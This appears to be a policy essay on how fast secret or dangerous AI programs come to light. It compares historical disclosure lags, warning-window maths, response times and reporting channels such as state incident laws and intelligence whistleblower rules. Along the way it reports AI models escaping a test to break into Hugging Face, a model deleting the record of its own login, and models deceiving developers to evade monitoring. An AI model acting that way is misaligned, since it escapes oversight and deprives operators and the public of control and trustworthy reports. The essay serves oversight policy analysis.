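### Alarms without technical detail

Some recent leaks have made insiders' worries public but given outsiders little to check. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

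This leak is valuable because several people at rival companies described similar fears. But it does not include a date for the first sign, and nobody published test results or logs. An outside expert could not tell from the leak whether a model had resisted shutdown, attacked another company or merely failed an unusually hard safety test. The companies' replies did not settle the question. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

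The reports about the NSA leave out just as much. VandeHei did not name the models that the administration had rejected or pulled back, explain what was wrong with them, or say when the first such case occurred. The delay before disclosure could therefore be a few weeks or more than a year. At least one other article, The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, revealed part of the practice and attributed the request to security concerns.

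A reader could reasonably conclude from these reports that officials have seen something dangerous, but officials might also have acted as a precaution, or because a model was good at breaking codes that the NSA wanted to keep breaking. Each explanation calls for a different response. A legislator could use the reports to demand a briefing, but a hospital deciding whether to disconnect an AI system would learn almost nothing from them.

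### What a classified program would lack

Suppose the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had belonged to an intelligence agency. Hugging Face would still have noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, because it did not know whose models they were. Unlike OpenAI, the agency would probably have said nothing on 21 July. The public would have known about the automated attack but might have blamed criminals or a foreign government.

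If the models had broken into a foreign ministry instead, even the notice might not have come, since a government may not want to admit that its network was breached. If an AI system wrongly puts people on a secret watch list, they might never learn what happened to them, like most of MKUltra's victims.

The cryptography secret was harder to contain because many organisations shared it. By early December, these included three AI companies, at least two American agencies, Britain's cybersecurity centre and companies such as Cloudflare. Anthropic and OpenAI had also made their discoveries separately, so neither could keep the subject secret by keeping quiet about its own work. A classified program, by contrast, can operate inside a single agency.

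Employees' freedom to talk mattered most in the Maven case. Google's employees could discuss the contract on a mailing list and then protest by name, which staff in a classified program could not do. Reuters' sources said that the pause in cryptography work had frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. Both groups would have much more to lose by telling a reporter if the NSA required them to get security clearances.

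The Intercept also had the advantage of knowing what to ask for. The public knew the Pentagon's AI deals existed, so its reporters could request the contracts and sue when they did not get them. Reporters can't describe the records they want from a program they don't know exists. Even when a program is known, the government can black out the most important parts of the records.

The Minab strike involved a classified military system, but classification could not hide the deaths of about 120 children in a foreign town. When a secret program does sudden physical damage, people will therefore often learn of the damage before anyone can identify the cause.

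### How far to trust seven cases

The table has complete lags for only four secrets: the OpenAI models' escapes, the weaknesses in encryption, Google's work on Maven and the Pentagon contract. All four lasted less than eight months. Even if they were a random sample of AI secrets, this would not show that nearly all such secrets come out so quickly. If only 47% did, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05) that all four in the sample would.

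This table, like the list of older secrets, leaves out whatever is still hidden, so its cases are not a random sample. The bias is especially strong for secrets that began in 2026, since one that began in June could be in the table by early December only if it came out within about six months. Google's work on Maven is better evidence in this respect, because it could have stayed hidden for nine years but came out in under six months.

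The lags in the table are also less precise than they look, because they depend on the choice of start and end dates. OpenAI's agents may have misbehaved before anyone noticed in May, which would make that lag longer. The lag for the encryption weaknesses would be a few days longer if it were measured to 5 December, when the companies confirmed their role. These differences are small compared with the lags of 15 or 20 years in the older cases.

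The table's most serious limitation is that none of its seven secrets is a classified AI program whose existence the government hid from the public. OpenAI owned the models that attacked Hugging Face, private companies discovered the weaknesses in encryption, and the Pentagon had acknowledged Maven before Google's part in it came out. The closest match is the NSA's practice of holding back companies' models, and outsiders don't know how long that stayed secret. The lack of a closer match could mean that the government has never run a harmful AI program in complete secrecy, or that it has and nobody has exposed it yet.

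## How fast disclosure would have to be

Even a disclosure lag of under eight months, like those of the recent AI secrets, could be too long for a dangerous secret program. Whether it is depends on how long the danger takes to become serious harm and how long people with power take to act once they believe the warning.

A warning prevents the harm only if the whole chain, from the first sign of danger to the response, fits inside the warning window:

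recognition time + disclosure time + verification time + response time < warning window

In the invented case of the agency model that deleted the record of its own login, the total time was six months, including three months for verification.

The total time needed is the sum of the times for each stage, so a month saved at any stage helps equally. If an engineer risks prison to speak a year early and a committee then takes an extra year to act, the response comes no sooner. But stages can overlap, in which case the sum overstates the time needed. For example, the agency's director could have disconnected the model in May as a precaution, while the specialists were still waiting for their clearances.

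American law has applied a similar test to nuclear exports since 1978. Other countries sometimes need American approval to reprocess spent reactor fuel, which separates out plutonium that could go into a bomb. Before giving it, officials must consider above all whether the United States would get "timely warning" if a country diverted the material. *B-219816, Jan 28, 1988*, a legal opinion from Congress's auditors at GAO, describes how Leonard Weiss, a senior Senate staff member, defined timely warning with a calculation. The warning time is the time the country needs to turn the material into a bomb (conversion time) minus the time it takes someone to detect the diversion (detection time). The warning is timely if it is longer than the reaction time, which is the time needed for an effective diplomatic response.

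Detection time plus reaction time must be less than conversion time. This is the same inequality, with the diversion as the first sign and the bomb as the serious harm. Engineers can estimate conversion time from known chemistry and metalworking, but nobody has measured the warning window for a secret AI program.

### Why the doubling time is not the deadline

The time available for a warning depends on how fast capability grows and how much it must grow before a model can do serious harm, so the doubling time alone cannot show whether a leak would come too late. If capability doubles every 4.3 months and a model must become 32 times as capable to do serious harm, it needs five doublings, or about 22 months. A leak after a year would then leave almost ten months for action. If the model needs to become only 20% more capable, the window is about five weeks, and a leak after two months would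 be too late even though capability had not yet doubled.

Some windows don't depend on how fast capability grows. If the first sign of a flaw in a model appears on 1 June, and an agency plans to connect that model to an air defence network on 1 September, the window is three months.

For harm that does depend on growing capability, two numbers give the window. Let D be the doubling time in months, and suppose serious harm arrives once capability is k times its level at the first sign. Setting the growth after t months, 2^(t/D), equal to k and solving for t gives the window, W:

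W = D × log2(k)

The second term is the number of doublings needed. The table gives the window for the same two METR doubling times as before.

| Growth before serious harm (k) | Doublings needed | Window, doubling every 4.3 months | Window, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 8.6 months | 14 months |
| 8 times | 3 | 12.9 months | 21 months |
| 32 times | 5 | 21.5 months | 35 months |

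The values of k are assumptions, since no experiment has measured it. It would differ between dangers and depend on what the model's operators let it do. In the earlier example, an attack would need 30 hours of a human expert's time, and the model has a time horizon of five hours. If serious harm arrives when the model has an even chance of success, its horizon must grow to 30 hours, so k is 6 and the window is about 11 months. But the model already has a 14% chance on a single attempt. If it can make ten independent attempts and needs only one success, the chance of a disaster is already 79%, and there is practically no window left. Real attempts would be less independent, since models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, but a model that can retry many times still has a much lower k than one that gets a single chance.

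Doubling k adds only one doubling time to the window, so errors in k matter less than one might expect, and we can rule out very long delays without knowing k. Even with an instant response, a disclosure after ten years would come in time only if k were about 250 million at the shorter doubling time, or about 145,000 at the longer one. The median lag of the twelve older secrets was a little under ten years. If the first sign of danger came early in a program's life, and the danger grew with capability, a disclosure that slow would almost certainly come too late.

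### How long responses have taken

Publicity does not stop a harm by itself. The table gives the time from exposure to response in three American scandals.

| Exposure | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary at an FBI office, 8 March 1971 | FBI ends COINTELPRO, 27 April 1971 | 50 days |
| Tuskegee syphilis study, 25 July 1972 | Health department ends the study, 16 November 1972 | Under 4 months |
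| Tuskegee syphilis study, 25 July 1972 | National Research Act, 12 July 1974 | Almost 2 years |
| Snowden's first disclosure, 5 June 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act, 2 June 2015 | Almost 2 years |
| Snowden's first disclosure, 5 June 2013 | NSA stops collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, 29 November 2015 | Almost 2½ years |

The National Research Act required ethics boards to review research on people funded by the federal health department. It was a direct response to Tuskegee, according to The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*. Congress took almost two years to pass it, even though the final text passed by 72 votes to 14 in the Senate and 311 to 10 in the House.

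The study ended before the law changed. Merlin Duval, the assistant secretary for health, announced a review panel on 24 August 1972, a month after the newspaper story, according to SNAC's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel*. The panel advised stopping the study in October, and Duval ended it in November with his *Memorandum Terminating the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (1972). The panel did not advise the government to provide all necessary medical care for the survivors until March 1973, according to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. After the newspaper story, it therefore took about four months for the study to stop, eight months for officials to receive advice to treat the survivors, and two years for the law to protect people in future experiments.

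The study could have ended earlier. In 1969 the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which by then ran the study, convened a panel to review it. The panel recommended continuing, and the agency did, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2022). The people with the power to stop the study had the relevant facts three years before the public did, but saw no reason to stop it. Measuring response time from when a warning is believed leaves out delays like this.

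President Obama announced a review group two months after Edward Snowden's disclosures began, and the group reported in December 2013, six months after the first story. It found that the bulk collection of phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks. Peter Swire, one of its five members, argued in IAPP's *The USA FREEDOM Act, the President's Review Group* that people believed this finding because the group had received top-secret briefings. The administration then made some changes without waiting for Congress, such as requiring a judge to approve requests to use the records. But the collection itself continued until November 2015, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *NSA Ends Bulk Collection of Americans’ Telecommunications Data*.

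Congress might have taken even longer without a deadline of its own. The legal basis for the program was due to expire on 1 June 2015. ACLU's *NSA, Unplugged* describes nearly two years of fighting in court and in Congress, which sped up as that date approached. An appeals court ruled the program illegal on 7 May, and Obama signed the new law less than four weeks later.

Three scandals that ended in reform cannot give a typical response time, and they leave out exposures that achieved nothing. The secret raids on Cambodia continued for a year after The New York Times reported them. But an organisation that controls a dangerous system can stop it quickly if it wants to. Within six weeks of Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI paused its training for two weeks. One month is therefore a reasonable guess for a determined company or agency, and six months for one that wants a review first. The next table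 shows the six windows minus response times of one month, six months and two years. A negative number means the response comes too late even if disclosure is instant.

| Window (months) | Left after a one-month response | Left after a six-month response | Left after a two-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 7.6 | 2.6 | −15.4 |
| 12.9 | 11.9 | 6.9 | −11.1 |
| 14 | 13 | 8 | −10 |
| 21 | 20 | 15 | −3 |
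| 21.5 | 20.5 | 15.5 | −2.5 |
| 35 | 34 | 29 | 11 |

A two-year response fails in five of the six cases, and no leaker could make up for that delay. New laws can prevent later harms, but in an emergency the public needs someone who can switch the system off without a new law.

If the response takes six months, every window leaves some time for recognition, disclosure and verification, but the shortest leaves only 2.6 months for all three. The 12.9-month window leaves about seven months. If verification had taken no time, most of the recent AI secrets would have met that limit, but only two of the twelve older secrets would have.

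### The leak rate needed to meet a deadline

A deadline for disclosure also implies how readily insiders would have to talk. Rearranging the constant-risk formula, P = 1 − e^(−Npt), gives the combined leak rate of all insiders, Np, needed for a chance P of exposure within t years:

Np = −ln(1 − P) / t

For a 90% chance of exposure within six months, the disclosure rate would have to be 2.3 divided by 0.5, or about 4.6 per year. Spread over 1,000 insiders, that is 0.0046 per person per year.

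| Time left for disclosure | Combined yearly rate for a 50% chance | Combined yearly rate for a 90% chance | Rate per person for a 90% chance, 1,000 insiders | Rate per person for a 90% chance, 20 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.3 | 28 | 0.028 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 9.2 | 0.0092 | 0.46 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.0046 | 0.23 |
| 12 months | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.0023 | 0.12 |

A rate of 0.0046 means that about one insider in 217 exposes the secret each year. That is 19 times the highest rate Grimes estimated from past scandals and about 1,100 times the lowest. At the highest of those rates, a program would need almost 19,000 insiders to meet the six-month deadline. If only one leak in five persuades anyone, insiders would have to leak a total of about 23 times a year.

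No agency would tolerate a credible leak every eleven weeks. A program that leaked that often could not protect its legitimate secrets either, so its managers would cut the number of insiders or tighten security until the leaks stopped.

Insiders might leak faster than Grimes's rates suggest once they see a sign of danger. Those rates are averages over many years and many people, most of whom saw nothing alarming. The deadline requires a high leak rate only after the first sign of danger, and only about that danger. If 20 people have seen logs of a model deceiving its operators, each needs about an 11% chance of speaking within six months, and people who fear a catastrophe might well be that willing. But there are no data on how much fear raises the leak rate. Fear also cannot help if the insiders don't realise what they are looking at, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

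### Deadlines for bombs and epidemics

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. It estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, sets a goal of detecting a diversion in roughly that time, and uses the goal to decide how often to inspect. The table uses the conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, which are the same as in the 2001 edition, and the standard detection goals from 2001.

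| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Fresh compounds containing either of these | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either of these in used fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are based on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the country already has every facility it needs, has practised on dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. A deadline for AI disclosure should be pessimistic in the same way. If a secret model can attack a power grid, it would be unwise to assume that somebody will need months to work out how to use it.

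Even so, the one-month goal for metal is too slow by the IAEA's own figures, because detection alone uses up all the time the inequality allows. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, pointed out that a country could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the goal required anyone to notice. He checked the estimate of 7 to 10 days against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and calculated that Los Alamos had made its last uranium parts in nine days or less. He also argued that a month leaves no time for diplomatic pressure, or even for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its board to refer the matter to the Security Council.

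The goals may still do some good by making discovery more likely. The IAEA says that the risk of early detection can deter a country from diverting material. The risk of discovery might also deter an official from continuing to use a dangerous model, even if the discovery would come too late to undo the damage.

A disclosure deadline does little good if inspectors can't get in to verify what is disclosed. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors withdrew. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency reminded Iran on 30 July that its goal for verifying highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification was overdue. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that more than a year later Iran still had not let inspectors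 into the bombed sites or said what had happened to the uranium.

The missed deadline did at least give a warning. Everyone knew that an inspection was due and that Iran had not allowed it, so four Western governments could complain in November 2026. Nobody outside a secret AI program would know to schedule an inspection, so there would be no missed deadline to notice.

A vague deadline is easier to evade than a specific one. The 1978 law on nuclear exports required "timely warning" but did not define it in weeks. GAO examined approvals for plutonium shipments to Switzerland and Japan and found that both reports to Congress used nearly identical wording about timely warning. It also found too little analysis in them to show whether officials had applied the test properly. The reports relied partly on the two countries' good records. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing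 and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes the policy's history from 1978 to 1996 as one of "systematic dismantling".

Public health has a more detailed deadline, known as 7-1-7. Under this target, health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days. Frieden and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and the World Health Organization adopted it in 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. The article illustrates what delay can do with the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, in which doctors misdiagnosed the disease for months and more than 11,000 people died.

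*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Stage | Target | Median time | Longest time | Share that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | Same day | 24 days | 71% |
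| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 72 days | 49% |

Only 11 of the 41 events (27%) met all three targets. Officials themselves chose the events from those with enough data, so the figures may not be typical.

Splitting the deadline into stages showed where delays occurred. The most common obstacle to detection, accounting for 12 of 41, was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Reporting failures mattered more for notification. If investigators had similar figures for AI incidents, they could tell whether staff were missing signs of danger or noticing them and keeping quiet. Training would help staff who miss the signs, and better protection for people who speak up would help those who keep quiet.

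The other useful idea is to define a response that people can finish in a week. The seven actions include sending a team to investigate, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting treatment, and none requires the outbreak to be over. An AI equivalent might be to cut the model off from outside networks, preserve its logs and give an independent team access to it. Congress could then spend two years on a law without leaving the model running.

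AI lacks some of the advantages of nuclear safeguards and disease surveillance. The IAEA knows what it is looking for and how much of it matters, for example 8 kilograms of plutonium. An outbreak produces patients, who go to clinics that have nothing to hide. There is no agreed quantity of dangerous AI capability, and someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. False alarms are also harder to control. The IAEA usually designs its statistical tests to wrongly indicate missing material no more than 5% of the time, but nobody knows how often an engineer's worry about a model is groundless. If most such worries are groundless, verification will be slow when a quick answer is needed.

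### Harm without a first sign

A model might pass every test and then do serious damage the first time its operators trust it with something important. The first sign of danger is then the harm itself, so the window is zero and no disclosure of the danger can be fast enough. Learning about the program before anything goes wrong could still benefit the public, because legislators could then object to giving any such model control of a weapon or a power grid. The inequality omits this benefit because it measures time only from the first evidence of danger.

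Perhaps more often, nobody will notice the sign when it appears. Regular inspections can find it, but it may be old by then. If the window is 8.6 months and a response takes six, 2.6 months remain for everything else. Inspections every three months could therefore find a sign too late to act on it, while monthly inspections would leave at least 1.6 months for disclosure and verification.

### Faster progress

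The window formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If progress speeds up, every window shrinks, and the long ones shrink most. Suppose that each doubling takes a fraction r of the time that the previous one took. For n doublings, the window becomes

W = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each one is 20% shorter than the last, r is 0.8. The window for k = 4 falls only from 8.6 months to 7.7, but for k = 32 it falls from 21.5 months to 14.5. No window in this model can be longer than 21.5 months, however large k is. The model implies infinite capability at that point, so it must break down before then, but for a while a large k would give much less protection than it seems to.

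Some have read METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing a single jump to twice the pace. Such a jump would halve all the windows. The window for k = 4 would be 4.3 months, so a six-month response would always fail. For k = 8, an insider would have about two weeks to notice the danger, report it and convince others before the response had to begin.

Progress might slow instead. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slower pace that year or the next, once reinforcement learning (training models by trial and error) took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the window for k = 4 would be 14 months. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

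### Slow and reversible harm

The inequality treats harm as a single event, but when harm builds up gradually, a disclosure loses its value gradually too. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between abrupt diversion, in which a country takes enough material for a bomb all at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. The agency sets its timeliness goals to detect abrupt diversion.

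An AI system that wrongly puts people on a watch list might harm the same number of people every month. If the program would otherwise run for ten years, and disclosure and response together take five, the disclosure prevents half the harm. If the number of new victims instead doubles every year because the agency keeps expanding the system, a response after five years prevents 97% of the harm.

Some harm is also partly reversible. Officials can take a name off a watch list and pay compensation for a lost job. A newspaper story exposed the Tuskegee study 40 years after it began, too late for the men who had already died, but the government provided medical care for the survivors and later for their families. The last of the men died in January 2004, more than 31 years after the story, and ten of the participants' children still receive benefits, according to the CDC.

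## Which reporting channels could be fast enough

Several official channels have deadlines much shorter than the time a typical leak takes. In the tightest of the earlier examples, the warning window was 8.6 months and the response took six, which left 2.6 months, or about 79 days, to recognise the danger, report it and check the report. Most of the deadlines in the table fit easily into that time. But a deadline only starts when something triggers it, and many of the triggers either come after the harm or don't apply to a classified program.

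| Channel | Trigger | Who learns | Legal deadline | Reaches a classified program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" at an AI developer | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | State financial regulator | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Rarely |
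| Intelligence whistleblower law | An employee's complaint | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees | 14 days, then 7 more | Yes |
| Covert action notice | The president's approval | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally before the action starts | Yes, if the program counts as covert action |
| Special access program notice | A new program | Defence committees | 30 days before it starts, then yearly | Yes, at the Pentagon |
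| Executive Order 14409 | A company's plan to share a model | NSA and other agencies | None, because the scheme is voluntary | No, only company models |
| Detection from outside | Chips, power use, buildings | Anyone who looks | None | Sometimes, but seldom its harms |

### State laws on AI incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives developers of the largest AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. The law recognises four kinds:

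- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

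A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the clause on deception can therefore produce a report before any harm occurs. Reports under the other clauses would be more like accident reports, which may help prevent later accidents but not the first.

New York's law has the same four categories, but its deadline is much shorter and runs from a different point. According to the bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by failing to draw the obvious conclusion.

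This could have mattered at OpenAI, where staff saw an alert on 27 June 2026 but allowed the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion to continue. If New York's rule had been in force and the alert had triggered it, a report would have been due on 30 June, before the intrusion. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, possibly too late. But the incident may not have been reportable, because the agents injured nobody and it is debatable whether escaping from a hacking test meets the definition of deception.

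Both laws also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. This is the most promising part of either law for unreleased models. However, three months is longer than the 79 days in the tightest example, so if a developer found a danger just after sending one summary, the next could arrive too late.

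The public sees almost none of this because incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from both states' public records laws, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would let more officials see the same information, but not the public.

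Neither law has produced a public record yet. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will describe incidents in aggregate, without names, and cannot include anything that would compromise national security. New York's first summary is due a year later.

New York is still building its AI oversight office. In September, Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November, the state's attorney general created a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley Rein's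 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which may not be enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. This protection doesn't extend to reports made to journalists. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on what the company has done in response. Other staff, such as an engineer who comes across a problem by chance, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

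These laws would rarely cover a secret government program. Both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law defines developers as only people and nongovernmental organisations, so an agency that trains its own model has no obligations under it. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

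The state laws still cover a company's model when the company tests it in its own offices. Once an agency is using the model on a classified network, the company may not know what the model does there. If the model then helped choose the wrong target for a lawful military strike, the federal exclusion would probably apply, however many people died. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful activity, but someone would first have to find out about the activity and show that it was unlawful.

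Illinois is the third state to regulate the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its law, the newest, takes a different approach by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can find a danger that staff have missed or kept quiet about, but a year between audits is longer than the shortest warning window.

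### Intelligence whistleblowers

The engineer in the invented example, who found that an agency's model had deleted the record of its own login, works for an intelligence agency and so has a different reporting channel. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains that the ordinary whistleblower law for federal employees excludes intelligence staff. A separate 1998 law lets them and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general if they intend to tell Congress. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, the term includes a serious or flagrant problem, an abuse, or a violation of law. A model that conceals its actions from the people running it should count as a serious problem.

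The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the head of the agency or to the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies. That official has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If everyone obeys the law, Congress learns of the danger within about three weeks of the complaint. If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible or doesn't pass it on, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow instructions on how to contact them securely.

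The best-known test came in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine.

- 25 July: On the phone, Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election.
- 12 August: The officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies.
- 26 August: Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.
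- 2 September: Maguire's seven days ran out, and the committees had received nothing.
- 9 September: Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, but not what was in it.
- 25 September: The committees received the complaint.
- 26 September: The House intelligence committee published it, with a few deletions.

Atkinson used all 14 days, and Maguire missed the next deadline by 23 days. Even so, the public could read the complaint 45 days after the officer filed it and 63 days after the phone call. That would still fit within 79 days and is about as quick as the exposure of the secret bombing of Cambodia.

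But publicity probably did much to end the delay, which might otherwise have lasted much longer. Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, announced on 13 September that Maguire was withholding a complaint, and within a week newspapers had reported that it concerned Trump and Ukraine.

Maguire had held the complaint back on advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded that a president's phone call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so it was not an urgent concern. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, argued that this opinion had a chilling effect on oversight and that inspectors general should have the final say on what counts as an urgent concern. The House passed a bill with such a clause in 2021. The clause would remove the excuse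 Maguire used, but a slow or hostile agency head could still miss the deadline.

A model that an intelligence agency uses for spying fits the definition much better than a phone call does. But a similar argument could easily arise over a Pentagon targeting system, or over a company's model that officials have only asked the company to keep secret.

AI would also make the inspector general's job harder. Atkinson was assessing a complaint about a conversation, and the White House had a written record of it. In the invented example, checking the engineer's evidence took three months. But the law only requires a complaint to appear credible, so an inspector general could forward the evidence within 14 days and have specialists test it afterwards.

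Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. Some intelligence staff may have concluded from this that the official route is unsafe even for the official who runs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history of these laws, mentions the argument that employees who don't trust the process are more likely to stay silent or to take classified information outside it. An agency that wants fewer leaks therefore has its own reason to treat complaints fairly.

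### Notice to Congress

Congress doesn't always have to wait for a complaint, because the president must report covert action to it. Covert action is activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the American government's role becoming apparent. The president must approve it in writing and normally report it to the intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the party leaders in both houses and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee, eight people in all. A president who gives no notice beforehand must explain why and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", but the law doesn't set a number of days.

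Whether this covers an AI program depends on the program's purpose. Secretly using a model to sabotage a foreign power station would probably be covert action, but using it to read intercepted messages would not be, because the law excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. It also excludes traditional military operations. The agencies must still keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures, but someone in the agency first has to decide that a strange result in a log is significant.

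The Pentagon has a stricter rule for special access programs, the most tightly held kind. It must notify the defence committees at least 30 days before starting one, and it must report on these programs every year. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary of defence can leave information out of the annual report and give it only to each committee's chair and most senior opposition member.

Under these rules, some members of Congress learn that a program exists before anything has gone wrong. No other channel reliably provides this early notice. It is particularly useful for a danger that comes without a first sign, since a committee could insist from the beginning that the model stay off live weapons networks. The rules are much less useful once the program is running. If a first sign appears in April, just after an annual report, Congress may not learn of it until the next report,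 almost a year later.

They also depend on the president's honesty. In January 1986 President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran in writing and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Congress tightened the law in 1991, but kept the undefined phrase about timely notice.

### The federal preview of company models

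Federal officials may also see some company models before the public does. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Classified tests measure how well each model can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered by the scheme. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

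The 30 days are for examining a model just before its planned release, and they don't set a deadline for reporting it. A company that never plans to share a model therefore has nothing to submit, which the America First Policy Institute calls the "undisclosed-models loophole". The order lets developers ask whether a model still under development would qualify, but the institute points out that the order doesn't say whether or when officials could then test the model.

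The order's threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its developers, would not meet it unless it was also good at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the government may define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. Even if the public never sees them, collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

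Outsiders can't check how well the scheme works. According to Constantin, the White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline and said it was not classified, but declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified. Hiding the test questions makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, but the case for withholding an unclassified framework is much weaker. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress complained that the administration's AI strategy was "ad-hoc".

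The America First Policy Institute suggests three ways to close the loophole. Officials could interpret the voluntary scheme as covering undisclosed models. The president could require companies to hand over a new model as soon as it matches or beats their best existing one on the classified tests. Or companies could report regularly, for example monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reports would cover test scores, security weaknesses and how much computing power the companies use to run undisclosed models.

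Monthly reports would be fast enough for most purposes, since capability that doubles every 4.3 months grows by about 17% in a month. Regular reporting also has a big advantage over incident laws, because nobody has to decide that something has gone wrong before sending a report. The reports would only work as a warning if they included strange behaviour as well as test scores, and strange behaviour isn't on the institute's list.

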